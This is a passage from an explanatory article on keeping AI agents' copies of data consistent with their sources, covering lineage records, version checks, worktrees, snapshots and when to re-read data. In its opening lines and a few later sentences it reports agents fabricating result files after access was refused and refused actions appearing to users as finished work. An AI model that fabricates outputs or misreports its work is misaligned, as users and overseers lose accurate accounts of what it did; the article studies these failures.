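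Unclear tools are the explanation with the best experimental support, since Li and colleagues eliminated one kind of failure by changing a field's definition. But they don't explain every case. In Woo's test, the service refused access outright, and the agents still made up 5 result files in 12 runs. A confusing error message doesn't explain the journal app or the wiki program either, because an agent writes a fallback before anything has failed.

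Still, tools are the easiest part to fix. The question tool reported that the user had answered when it had received no answer. If it had returned an error instead, the agent might have stopped at the first question.

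## Can lineage records and version checks keep a copy tied to its source?

The pasted lamp price would have been easy to check if the script had included a record of the price's lineage. Two public standards describe what such a record can contain.

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards organisation W3C, describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, company or program that bears some responsibility for an activity. In the lamp example, the price table and the script are entities, and the session in which the AI agent read the table and wrote the script is an activity. The AI agent and the manager who asked for the script are both agents in W3C's sense.

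One thing can correspond to several entities. The price table before the June increase and the table after it are separate entities, and the 40 in the script derives from the earlier one.

W3C also distinguishes between using something and deriving something from it. A painter may mix a paint but never apply it, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, an AI agent may open thirty files and take the value it writes from one of them. The harness can log all thirty, but PROV has no rule for identifying which file the value came from.

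OpenLineage's *Object Model* covers data pipelines, which are programs that regularly turn some tables into others. A job is a defined piece of work, such as the Monday lamp report. A run is one execution of the job, and datasets are what it reads and writes. The software normally sends a timestamped message when a run starts and another when it finishes. Optional fields hold the code version and, if the database keeps versions, the version of each dataset. A dataset is usually a whole table, so the basic record shows that the report read the price table but not which price it used.

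For an agent's output, a useful record would be more specific:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | sales database, table `prices`, row `lamp` |
| Version read | 17 |
| Time read | 11 May, 10:04 |
| Transformation | none, value copied unchanged |
| Made by | agent session 212, for the warehouse manager |
| Copied to | `lamp_report.py`, line 3 |

With this record, a program can compare version 17 with the current version and flag the line if they differ. If the agent had calculated a total, the transformation field would hold the formula and its inputs, so someone could recalculate it after a correction. But the record doesn't change the 40 in the script, so a person or program still has to compare the versions and act on the result.

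### What happened when banks had to do this

Banks have been trying to document their data for more than a decade. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published BCBS 239, a set of 14 principles on how banks should collect and report risk data. According to SAS's *Series* (2014), a software vendor's guide to the principles, Principle 3, on accuracy, says banks should strive for one authoritative source for each type of risk and reconcile their risk data with their accounts.

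The largest banks had three years to comply with the Basel Committee's principles for risk data aggregation. In November 2023, the Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* reported that 2 of 31 banks fully complied, and that none of the principles was fully in place at every bank. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, cites figures from the consultancy PwC showing that the banks' average score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. The European Central Bank has made fixing the remaining shortcomings a supervisory priority through 2027.

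The 2 in 31 figure reflects more than lineage, because the principles also cover governance and how quickly a bank can produce reports. But in January 2026 remarks that Kutler quotes, the Committee did blame the "resource-intensive nature of identifying and maintaining data lineage", along with old systems and data spread over many places.

Regulators were pressing these banks, and most still fell short. A software team that records lineage by hand will probably fall behind too. A harness could remove most of the labour by writing the record at every tool call, but only for data that the agent reads through the harness.

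### Five ways to keep a copy in step

| Remedy | Applied to the lamp price | What holds by design |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | the script queries the database on every run | the file holds no price that can drift |
| Version check | a write succeeds only if the price list is still at the version the agent read | no write overwrites a version the agent hasn't seen |
| Generated copy | a program rebuilds the price file, and the build fails if the result differs | the copy matches the source at the time of the build |
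| One writer | only the sales system can change prices | no two systems make conflicting changes |
| Reference lookup | a program looks up "PL-2291" before accepting the comment | the identifier exists in the registry |

These guarantees hold if the software works correctly and no one bypasses it. They don't show that agents do better work with these remedies, which has to be tested by experiment.

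A pointer is the simplest remedy, and it is enough for the lamp report. An agent that has to reason about a value needs to check its copy against the source just before acting, as Opus did in the seven runs where it avoided the database wipe. A version check makes that comparison mandatory.

### Version 17 and version 18

The method comes from databases. A database can prevent conflicts by locking a record while someone works on it, but then everyone else has to wait. In 1981 H. T. Kung and John Robinson described an alternative, optimistic concurrency control. Each user works without a lock, and just before the write, the system checks whether anyone has changed the data the user read. If so, the user starts again. This suits agents, which may take minutes between a read and a write.

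Web servers offer the same check through two headers, which are labelled lines sent with a request or reply. The server's reply includes an `ETag`, which identifies the current version. The client can send that value back in an `If-Match` header when it requests a change, and the server then makes the change only if the version is still the same.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to raise every price by 5%. While the agent is working, someone in sales changes the lamp price from €40 to €44.

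| Step | Version on the server | Lamp price on the server |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the list and receives `ETag: "17"` | 17 | €40.00 |
| A salesperson saves the new lamp price | 18 | €44.00 |
| The agent sends €42.00 with `If-Match: "17"`, and the server refuses | 18 | €44.00 |
| The agent reads the list again and receives `ETag: "18"` | 18 | €44.00 |
| The agent sends €46.20 with `If-Match: "18"`, and the server accepts | 19 | €46.20 |

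Without the condition, the server would have saved €42.00 in the third step, and the salesperson's change would have disappeared without an error. In a database, the conditional write is a single statement:

`UPDATE price_list SET lamp = 42.00, version = version + 1 WHERE version = 17`

If the list is already at version 18, no row matches and the database changes nothing. It returns "0 rows updated" instead of an error, so the harness has to turn that result into a clear refusal.

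The check protects the salesperson's edit, but €46.20 could still be the wrong price. If sales had already included the 5% rise in the €44, the agent has applied it twice.

### The gap between the check and the write

A version check protects the data only if nothing can change between the check and the write. A database statement can do both in one operation, but an agent that reads the version in one tool call and writes in the next leaves time for the record to change.

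*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on a real database, using 16 operations such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. When a program checked the record and wrote to it in separate steps, and the researchers forced a change between the two, 45.5% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. Guards that checked and wrote in a single step allowed no unsafe writes.

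The separate check did far better when changes arrived at random. It let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66.0% for writing with no check in one busy configuration. A separate check can therefore look nearly perfect in ordinary testing. But the program took less than a millisecond to check and write, and a gap of seconds between two tool calls gives other writers much more time to change the record.

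Version checks were also safer when the harness recorded the version number as the agent read the data. This produced no unsafe writes, whereas 4.9% of decisions led to one when the model had to supply the number. If a model shown version 17 wrote 18 by mistake, and someone had just saved a harmful version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number correctly and had unsafe-write rates of at most 1.1%. Zheng and colleagues tested only open models of modest size, so larger ones may make this mistake less often, but a harness can easily store the number.

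### Refusing too much and too little

A version check treats every change the same, so the server would also have refused the agent's write if the salesperson had only corrected a typo.

In the same experiment, the version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes. A condition check, which tests only the facts that make an action safe, blocked none. Before an agent deletes an unused file, for instance, it tests that nothing refers to the file and that nobody has already deleted it. Agents safely completed 74.4% of the scripted tasks with condition checks and 38.1% with version checks. The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so these percentages don't predict how often a system in real use would block a harmless change.

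A condition check covers only the conditions someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that weren't on the list, and the condition check missed all of them. The version check caught three, because they changed the record it monitored. The other two involved a different table. In one, an agent was about to delete an unused file when another program started using it. The program recorded this in a separate table of references, so the file's version number stayed the same.

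With the missing condition added, the check caught references that were already saved, but when another program was still saving one, the deletion went through in all 100 trials. The researchers stopped these errors by making both programs lock the file's record first, which brings back the waiting that optimistic control was meant to avoid.

A refusal can also lead an agent to try again when it shouldn't. The researchers told four small models that the database had blocked an action that was no longer safe, and varied what else they told them:

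| What the model learned after the refusal | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a reading from a copy that might be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard still applied to these retries, so the difference was in wasted attempts, not damage. It would matter much more in a system that only warns the agent, as *CoAgent* (2026) proposes. The paper argues that a refusal discards good work along with bad, whereas a language model can judge whether a conflict matters and redo only the affected steps. That could save a lot of effort with a capable model. But a simple alert about a changed file only partly helped the models in Liu, Fang and Qian's document test. That result and the 48.2%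 are both reasons to keep a hard check behind any warning.

### Checking everything the agent has read

An ordinary version check covers only the record an agent is about to change, so it would have missed the outdated `REQUIRE_AUTH` setting that one agent copied from `config.py` into a new file.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system called STORM that would. It gives every file a version number and keeps a list, `S`, of each file the agent has read and the version it saw:

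`a write is valid  ⇔  for every file g in S, version read(g) = current version(g)`

If `config.py` has changed, STORM refuses the write to the new file too. It returns the current contents of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed. STORM doesn't have to track which file a value came from, but it refuses more writes, since a change to any of thirty files blocks the write even if the agent used only one.

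To test STORM, the researchers removed much of the code from 16 Python projects and had agents write it again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% for teams whose agents worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards, and 66.4% for a single agent. STORM also beat separate copies with the two other models, but the single agent had a higher average per project than STORM (75.3% against 70.5% with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 65.2% against 63.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro).

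The version check may account for only part of the gain, because STORM's agents also saw each other's work as it happened and left comments explaining their changes. The comparison with separate copies doesn't isolate these effects.

Even this check runs only when an agent writes something. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that sorts support tickets and passes its decisions to other agents. In 3% of its sessions, the agent passed on a decision based on the first version of a ticket, and the reporter then changed the ticket. No check took place because the agent had written nothing. PlanFence closes this gap for plans with declared sources.

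### Keeping watch over documents and search indexes

Instruction files and other documents paraphrase the code, so a program can't check them by comparing the two texts, but it can check whether the code has changed since someone wrote the document. The usual tool is a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The document stores the hash of its source, and a program later recalculates the hash and compares the two.

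In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) stores such a hash with a map of project knowledge that her agents use. She also found errors in documents without one. A checklist for reviewers had grown to 35 rules while its heading still listed 29, and the README for a library of agent skills contained three different counts. A program could have caught both errors by counting. She didn't measure whether the errors, or the hash, affected the agents' work.

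A hash mismatch shows that the source has changed, but the document may still be correct, for example if a developer only fixed a comma in the code. Like any version check, a hash also can't detect that a document was wrong from the start.

Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, built a drift detector for a 108,000-line multiplayer game he wrote with Claude Code. The project had 34 documents describing its parts, and a table listed each part's source files. At the start of every session, a script checked recent commits and added a warning to the agent's context if a part's source files had changed but its document had not.

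He did this because outdated documents had led agents, on at least two occasions, to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a document about combat still described an old way of storing a character's statistics, and the agent connected the damage calculation to it. The code looked correct, and the mistake surfaced only in testing. Keeping the documents current took him one to two hours a week. He doesn't report how many warnings the detector gave, how many were useful, or whether such mistakes became rarer, so its benefit is unknown.

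A similar tool at Amazon recorded no problems during a 43-day trial, which Masoero (2026) describes in *Mind the Gap: A Deployed Multi-Agent System for Documentation Maintenance*. The trial covered the documentation of a service for running A/B tests. One agent watched 18 code packages for changes, looked up the affected pages in a registry of 21 documents, and asked a language model whether each page was now out of date.

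Over the same period, other parts of the system found 92 gaps in the documentation, mostly by comparing the answers an agent drafted for support tickets with those engineers gave. More than 90% of the gaps were missing topics rather than stale pages. The trial doesn't show whether the watcher found nothing because little had drifted or because the drift was in code outside its registry.

Filling the gaps helped. When the agent answered 35 of the tickets again using the repaired documentation, judges who didn't know which answer was newer preferred the new one in 71.4% of cases. With so few tickets, the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 84%. But this benefit came from comparing agents' answers with people's, and a version check would not have found most of those gaps.

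Search indexes are another kind of copy. Many coding tools index a project so that agents can find code quickly, and the index can lag behind the code. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng and colleagues (2026) changed how programs have to call certain functions in 17 examples, then gave models either the old or the new code as context. With only the old code, one model wrote calls that no longer worked in 15 examples, and another did so in 13. Neither model did so with only the new code. The sample is small, and a changed function call is an unusually direct kind of staleness.

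Jarmak recommends a gate that compares the version of the code in the index with the version the agent is editing, and withholds results that don't match. The agent can fall back on a plain text search of the current files. The gate needs to compare hashes of the files themselves, not just commit numbers, because two agents can start from the same commit and make different uncommitted edits. It also has to cover any cache of earlier search results, or an outdated result can bypass it.

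### Generated copies and single writers

If a program can generate a copy from its source, nobody has to judge whether the two still agree. The lamp report could take its price from a file that a program generates from the price list. Each time someone submits a code change, the build system reruns the generator and compares the result with the stored file. If a colleague has set the lamp price to 36 to try out a discount, the build fails.

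This check runs only when there is a build. When sales raises the price in June, nobody has changed any code, so no build starts and the stored file stays at 40. A team can fix this by running the build every night or whenever a price changes in the database. Generation also works only for content that a program can derive, such as a list of functions or settings, which excludes the reasons for a design.

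Giving each fact a single writer prevents conflicting edits but doesn't fix old copies that readers already hold. Dividing the work cleanly can also be hard. In the STORM experiments, a manager agent gave each worker its own files, but 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another worker's files when there were up to four workers, and 35.1% did when there were up to eight.

A version check can also control which worker is allowed to write. Jarmak describes a worker that loses contact, so the system gives its job to another. The first worker is still running and later tries to save its result. Her solution is to number each assignment and have the storage system refuse writes that carry an old number. The check has to happen where the data is stored, because the first worker has no sign that anything is wrong.

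### References, and sources that are wrong

A reference lookup catches invented sources that the other remedies can miss. W3C's standard allows an entity to be "real or imaginary", so a lineage record that traces the lamp price to list PL-2291 would be valid even if that list didn't exist. Before accepting the record, a program should look up PL-2291 in the company's register of price lists and reject the record if the list isn't there.

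The same check works for file paths. Xu and Wu report that for 24 days, an instruction file in the Codex CLI repository contained a line directing agents to update a document that no longer existed. Their one-sentence rule for settling conflicts wouldn't have fixed that line, but a build that checked whether every path existed would have flagged it on the first day.

A successful lookup doesn't show that the record supports the claim or, in a catalogue as open as Google Scholar, that the work exists. An agent can also enter events that never happened in a lineage record. In the planning session with sixteen empty answers, a record written by the agent would probably have named the user as the source of each decision, while one written by the harness would have shown sixteen empty replies.

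All five remedies also depend on someone knowing about the copy. OpenLineage gets its information about datasets from the jobs that report to it, so if an agent types a price into a slide or an email, that copy never appears in its records and nobody gets a warning about it when the price changes.

The authoritative source can be wrong too. Suppose a salesperson enters the lamp's price as €4.40 instead of €44. The query returns 4.40, the version check passes, the generated file matches and the lineage is accurate. The error shows up only when someone compares the price with a record that doesn't come from the same database, such as a supplier's invoice or the signed price list. The Basel principles require banks to make this kind of comparison by reconciling their risk data with their accounts. The comparison works only if the second record has been kept separate from the first.

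## When is a separate copy the better choice?

Some copies work better when they aren't updated to match their source. For example, a supplier's invoice can reveal a mistyped price in the price database only because nobody updates the invoice from that database.

Suppose an agent is valuing the lamps for a report. At 9:00 it reads the price, €40, and writes down a total of €20,000. At 9:02 the sales department raises the price to €44. At 9:05 the agent reads the price again for a breakdown by warehouse, which adds up to €22,000. Both prices were current when the agent read them, but the report gives two values for the same lamps. The agent could have avoided this by reading the price once and using it throughout.

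The strongest argument against always returning to the live source is that a job with many steps needs inputs that agree with one another. A live source can also be slow, expensive or offline. Another agent may be halfway through editing it, and a mistaken deletion there affects every reader at once.

Unlike a shadow copy, a deliberate copy has a known origin, a known date, a limited purpose and a planned end:

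| Copy | Origin | Date | Purpose | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worktree | a recorded commit | when the agent branched off | one coding task | someone merges or deletes it |
| Frozen snapshot | a named version of the data | when someone took it | one analysis | people keep it with the result, then delete both |
| Backup | the live system | when the backup ran | restoring lost data | newer backups replace it |
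| Local store | the slow service | the last refresh | quick answers | a timer triggers the next refresh |

### A working folder for each agent

Programmers who run several agents on one project often give each its own git worktree, which Git's manual describes as an additional working folder attached to the same repository. Each worktree has its own files and normally its own branch, so one agent can leave a function half rewritten without breaking another agent's tests.

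By default, Claude Code starts a worktree from the main branch on the team's server. According to Anthropic's documentation, it downloads that branch only if nobody has done so in the last 24 hours, and it uses the local version if the download fails. A new worktree can therefore start a day behind. When a session ends, Claude Code asks before deleting a worktree that contains new work.

A worktree can also contain shadow copies. Git usually doesn't track `.env` files, which hold passwords and keys, so Claude Code has an option to copy them into each new worktree. If someone later replaces a leaked key in the main folder, existing worktrees keep the old one, and merging won't update it.

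Worktrees also separate only files. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that parallel agents still share databases, ports and outside services unless someone separates those too. Two agents in different worktrees can overwrite each other's test data.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested worktrees with a manager agent that divided the work among several others. For comparison, they ran teams in a single shared folder and told the agents to stay out of each other's files. These are the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

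| | One agent | Team in a shared folder | Team in worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Rebuilding Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Liu and colleagues found the reverse with STORM, whose agents also share a folder but can't write if a file they have read has changed. STORM's lead was largest on projects whose parts depended heavily on one another, where it passed 70.9% of tests and worktree teams passed 36.3%, well below a single agent's 59.5%. That group is only part of a set of 16 projects. The two studies are compatible if worktrees are better than a shared folder without checks but worse than one with them. Whether worktrees are better than a folder without checks is uncertain for the Python libraries, because Liu and colleagues found that worktrees had no advantage over simple instructions on them (63.8% against 65.4%).

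A worktree postpones conflicts until the merge. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) replayed merges between pairs of agent pull requests that had been open at the same time. The text conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. In 15.1% of the conflicts, both agents had created the same new file with different contents. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests are more likely to conflict, which is a reason to merge small pieces early.

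Git reports some conflicts between separate copies but misses others. If one agent adds a required input to a function while another writes a new call to the old version, git may merge both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program then fails. Anthropic's *parallel sessions and subagents* recommends worktrees for tasks that touch different files. Tasks that share files should run one after another in a single session.

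tianpan.co points out that worktrees don't help when someone switches branches inside an agent's own folder, or when the main branch moves on during a long task. For the first problem, the post suggests that the harness insert the current branch and commit into the context at every turn. The second requires updating the worktree and testing again before the merge.

### Snapshots and backups

A snapshot of the data lets someone repeat an analysis and get the same answer. If a report on lamp prices uses a price list saved at 9:00, a colleague can check the sums in October, even if prices have changed. The report has to include the snapshot's date, or readers may take the old prices for current ones.

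Researchers use snapshots for the same reason. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark on updating software tests, runs each task in a worktree fixed at a specific past version of the project. Otherwise, two agents tested a month apart might face different code.

A backup is useful because it doesn't change when the source does. A copy that mirrored every change immediately would also mirror an accidental deletion. Grigorev's automatic backups had a similar weakness, since they disappeared along with his database. A backup becomes a shadow copy if an agent starts answering questions from it.

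### Local copies of a slow source

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulated a company that tracks its software licences. One of its sources accepts only 60 requests a minute, so an agent that looked up 600 licences one at a time would need ten minutes. The agent in the study instead answered most questions from a local store, which refreshed licence assignments daily, prices weekly and contract terms monthly.

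The simulation recorded every change in a log, which the researchers used to compute the correct answers. They counted an answer as a freshness error if it was wrong when the agent gave it but had been right when the store last read the data. Twenty-eight days after the store was built, 4 of 180 answers were freshness errors with scheduled refreshes, compared with 45 without them. After one day, the number of freshness errors was the same with or without refreshes.

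The important factor was the time since the last refresh compared with how often the data changed. The store's age didn't matter, because scheduled refreshes kept replacing its contents. The main comparison used one model and one invented company, so the numbers won't carry over to other systems, but the mechanism should.

### An experiment in which fresh reads did worse

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), the paper on the checker that missed changed requirements in the PlanFence study, also compared fresh reads with an old snapshot. Four agents worked on the same coding problem and wrote to one shared record. In one condition, all four kept reading the current record. In the other, one agent stopped reading it after step 5 and worked from a snapshot taken at the start.

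A model acting as judge rated the final work as corrupted in 29.1% of the 499 runs with a snapshot and 40.6% of the 500 fresh runs. The difference is too large to be chance, and it is the opposite of what Khan expected. The snapshot helped on 10 of the 20 tasks, hurt on 6 and made no difference on 4.

Khan's explanation is that agents reading the same current record all proposed patches for the same next step. The agent with the old snapshot went back to earlier parts, so the team worked on more of the problem. If he is right, assigning the agents different steps should also help, and they could all keep reading the current record, but he didn't test that.

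Khan cautions that all four agents were writing to a single shared record, which S-Bus isn't designed for. When each agent had its own record to write, the judge rated all 600 runs as coherent, whether or not S-Bus blocked writes based on outdated reads. A perfect score in both conditions may also mean that the test was too easy to reveal a difference. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, the small model that also ran the agents, and Khan hasn't compared its ratings on this question with human ones. Although the experiment is a good reason not to assume that fresher data is always better, it is only weak evidence for preferring stale data.

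### How strictly should an agent follow the official record?

An agent can be given the current record and still ignore it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (September 2026) tested this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, using simulated procurement projects. The agent had to carry out each step once, when the user asked for it and the earlier steps were done. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them redone.

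The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only how the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps reached the agent. A run succeeded only if the agent handled every step correctly. The table shows the success of Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, with 128 runs in each cell:

| What the agent got | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
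| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agent also did better with a list it kept itself (70%) than with the accurate checklist (55%), although nobody verified its list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to follow what it has written than what it has only read. The result is a rare case of an agent's own copy working better than the official record, but the agent still repeated finished steps, and the gate worked far better.

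The gate depends on its record being right. When the researchers added errors to the record, success fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per run, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. A single step wrongly marked as done was enough to make a run fail, because the gate then blocked the real step and the agent could not override it.

Two outside benchmarks gave mixed results. On airline customer service, where checking the policy can catch many of the likely mistakes, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. The other benchmark, PM-Bench, requires the agent to recognise from ordinary text that something is due. The smaller model scored 63% on it with only the conversation and 55% with the strictest gate, which blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

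Enforcement is worth having where mistakes are common and can be identified from the record alone. The user also needs to hear about refusals. In one set of runs with the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused actions looked to the user like finished work. When the agent got a notice of the refusal in the same turn, none of the refused actions looked finished.

### What if two official records disagree?

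Someone has to decide which record a gate should enforce. Suppose the sales database prices the lamp at €44 and the finance department's signed list puts it at €42. The agent shouldn't take the newer figure just because it is newer, since it may be a typo or a change nobody approved. Both figures can be right if sales sets the price for customers and finance sets the value for insurance. In that case the team only needs to label each figure with its use.

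If both departments claim to set the customer price, someone with authority over both should decide. A useful written rule names the record that governs each fact, who may change it, and who settles disputes. Geng and Neubig's agents had such a rule. The main branch was the only official version, and an agent whose changes conflicted with it had to fix them. That was easy to arrange because one manager agent assigned all the work, whereas departments with different managers have to negotiate their rule.

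Even an undisputed record can be wrong, like the lamp price mistyped as €4.40. Suppose an agent handling an order notices the error because the wholesaler paid its supplier €30 for each lamp. If the agent uses the listed price, it sells the lamps at a heavy loss, but if it quietly substitutes €44, it creates a shadow copy and everyone else still gets €4.40. The agent would do better to hold the order, show both figures to whoever owns the price list, and let that person correct the database.

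Stopping to ask makes sense when the disagreement would change what the agent does, no written rule settles it, and a wrong guess would be hard to reverse. The agent can mention smaller discrepancies in its final report, as Claude Code did when an instruction file contradicted the code. Zhang and colleagues also recommend asking when a request doesn't match any step in the record. tianpan.co proposes testing agents by switching the branch during a session and grading whether they notice and ask.

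The agent also needs a working way to ask, which the planning agent with sixteen empty answers didn't have.

### Four questions before reusing a copy

An agent or its user can choose between a copy and a fresh read by asking what an error would cost, how often the source changes, what a fresh read costs, and whether the action can be undone. If changes arrive at random but at a steady average rate, as in ChurnBench's simulation, the first three fit into a short calculation:

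`chance the copy is stale = 1 − e^(−days since the last read / average days between changes)`

`reuse the copy if:  chance it is stale × cost of an error < cost of a fresh read`

If the lamp price changes every 100 days on average, a week-old copy has about a 7% chance of being stale. If a wrong report costs €100 to correct, reusing the copy costs €7 on average. A database query costs almost nothing, so the agent should read the price again. Even a web search costs only about half a cent and takes up to two seconds, according to *ToolCaching* (2026).

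The rate of change is often a guess, though rough categories help. The instructions for human raters in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrast stock prices, which may need to be read again within seconds, with the list of UN members, a copy of which may be fine for a year. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes a simpler rule that leaves out the costs and reuses a stored answer only if its estimated chance of being stale is below a fixed limit.

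The calculation is unreliable when the action can't be undone, because a small error in the guessed rate could hide a very large loss. In that case, the agent should read the source immediately before acting and use a version check if the system supports one.

| Job | Cost of an error | Source changes | Fresh read | Can someone undo it? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the UN members | low | rarely | cheap | yes | reuse the copy |
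| Value the lamps on Monday | moderate | a few times a year | cheap | yes, with a corrected report | read once, then freeze for that report |
| Rewrite a module over three hours | moderate | several times a day | cheap, but changes interrupt the work | yes, until the merge | use a worktree, then update and test before merging |
| Empty a test database | severe if it is production | rarely | cheap | perhaps not | read the target again and show it to a person |
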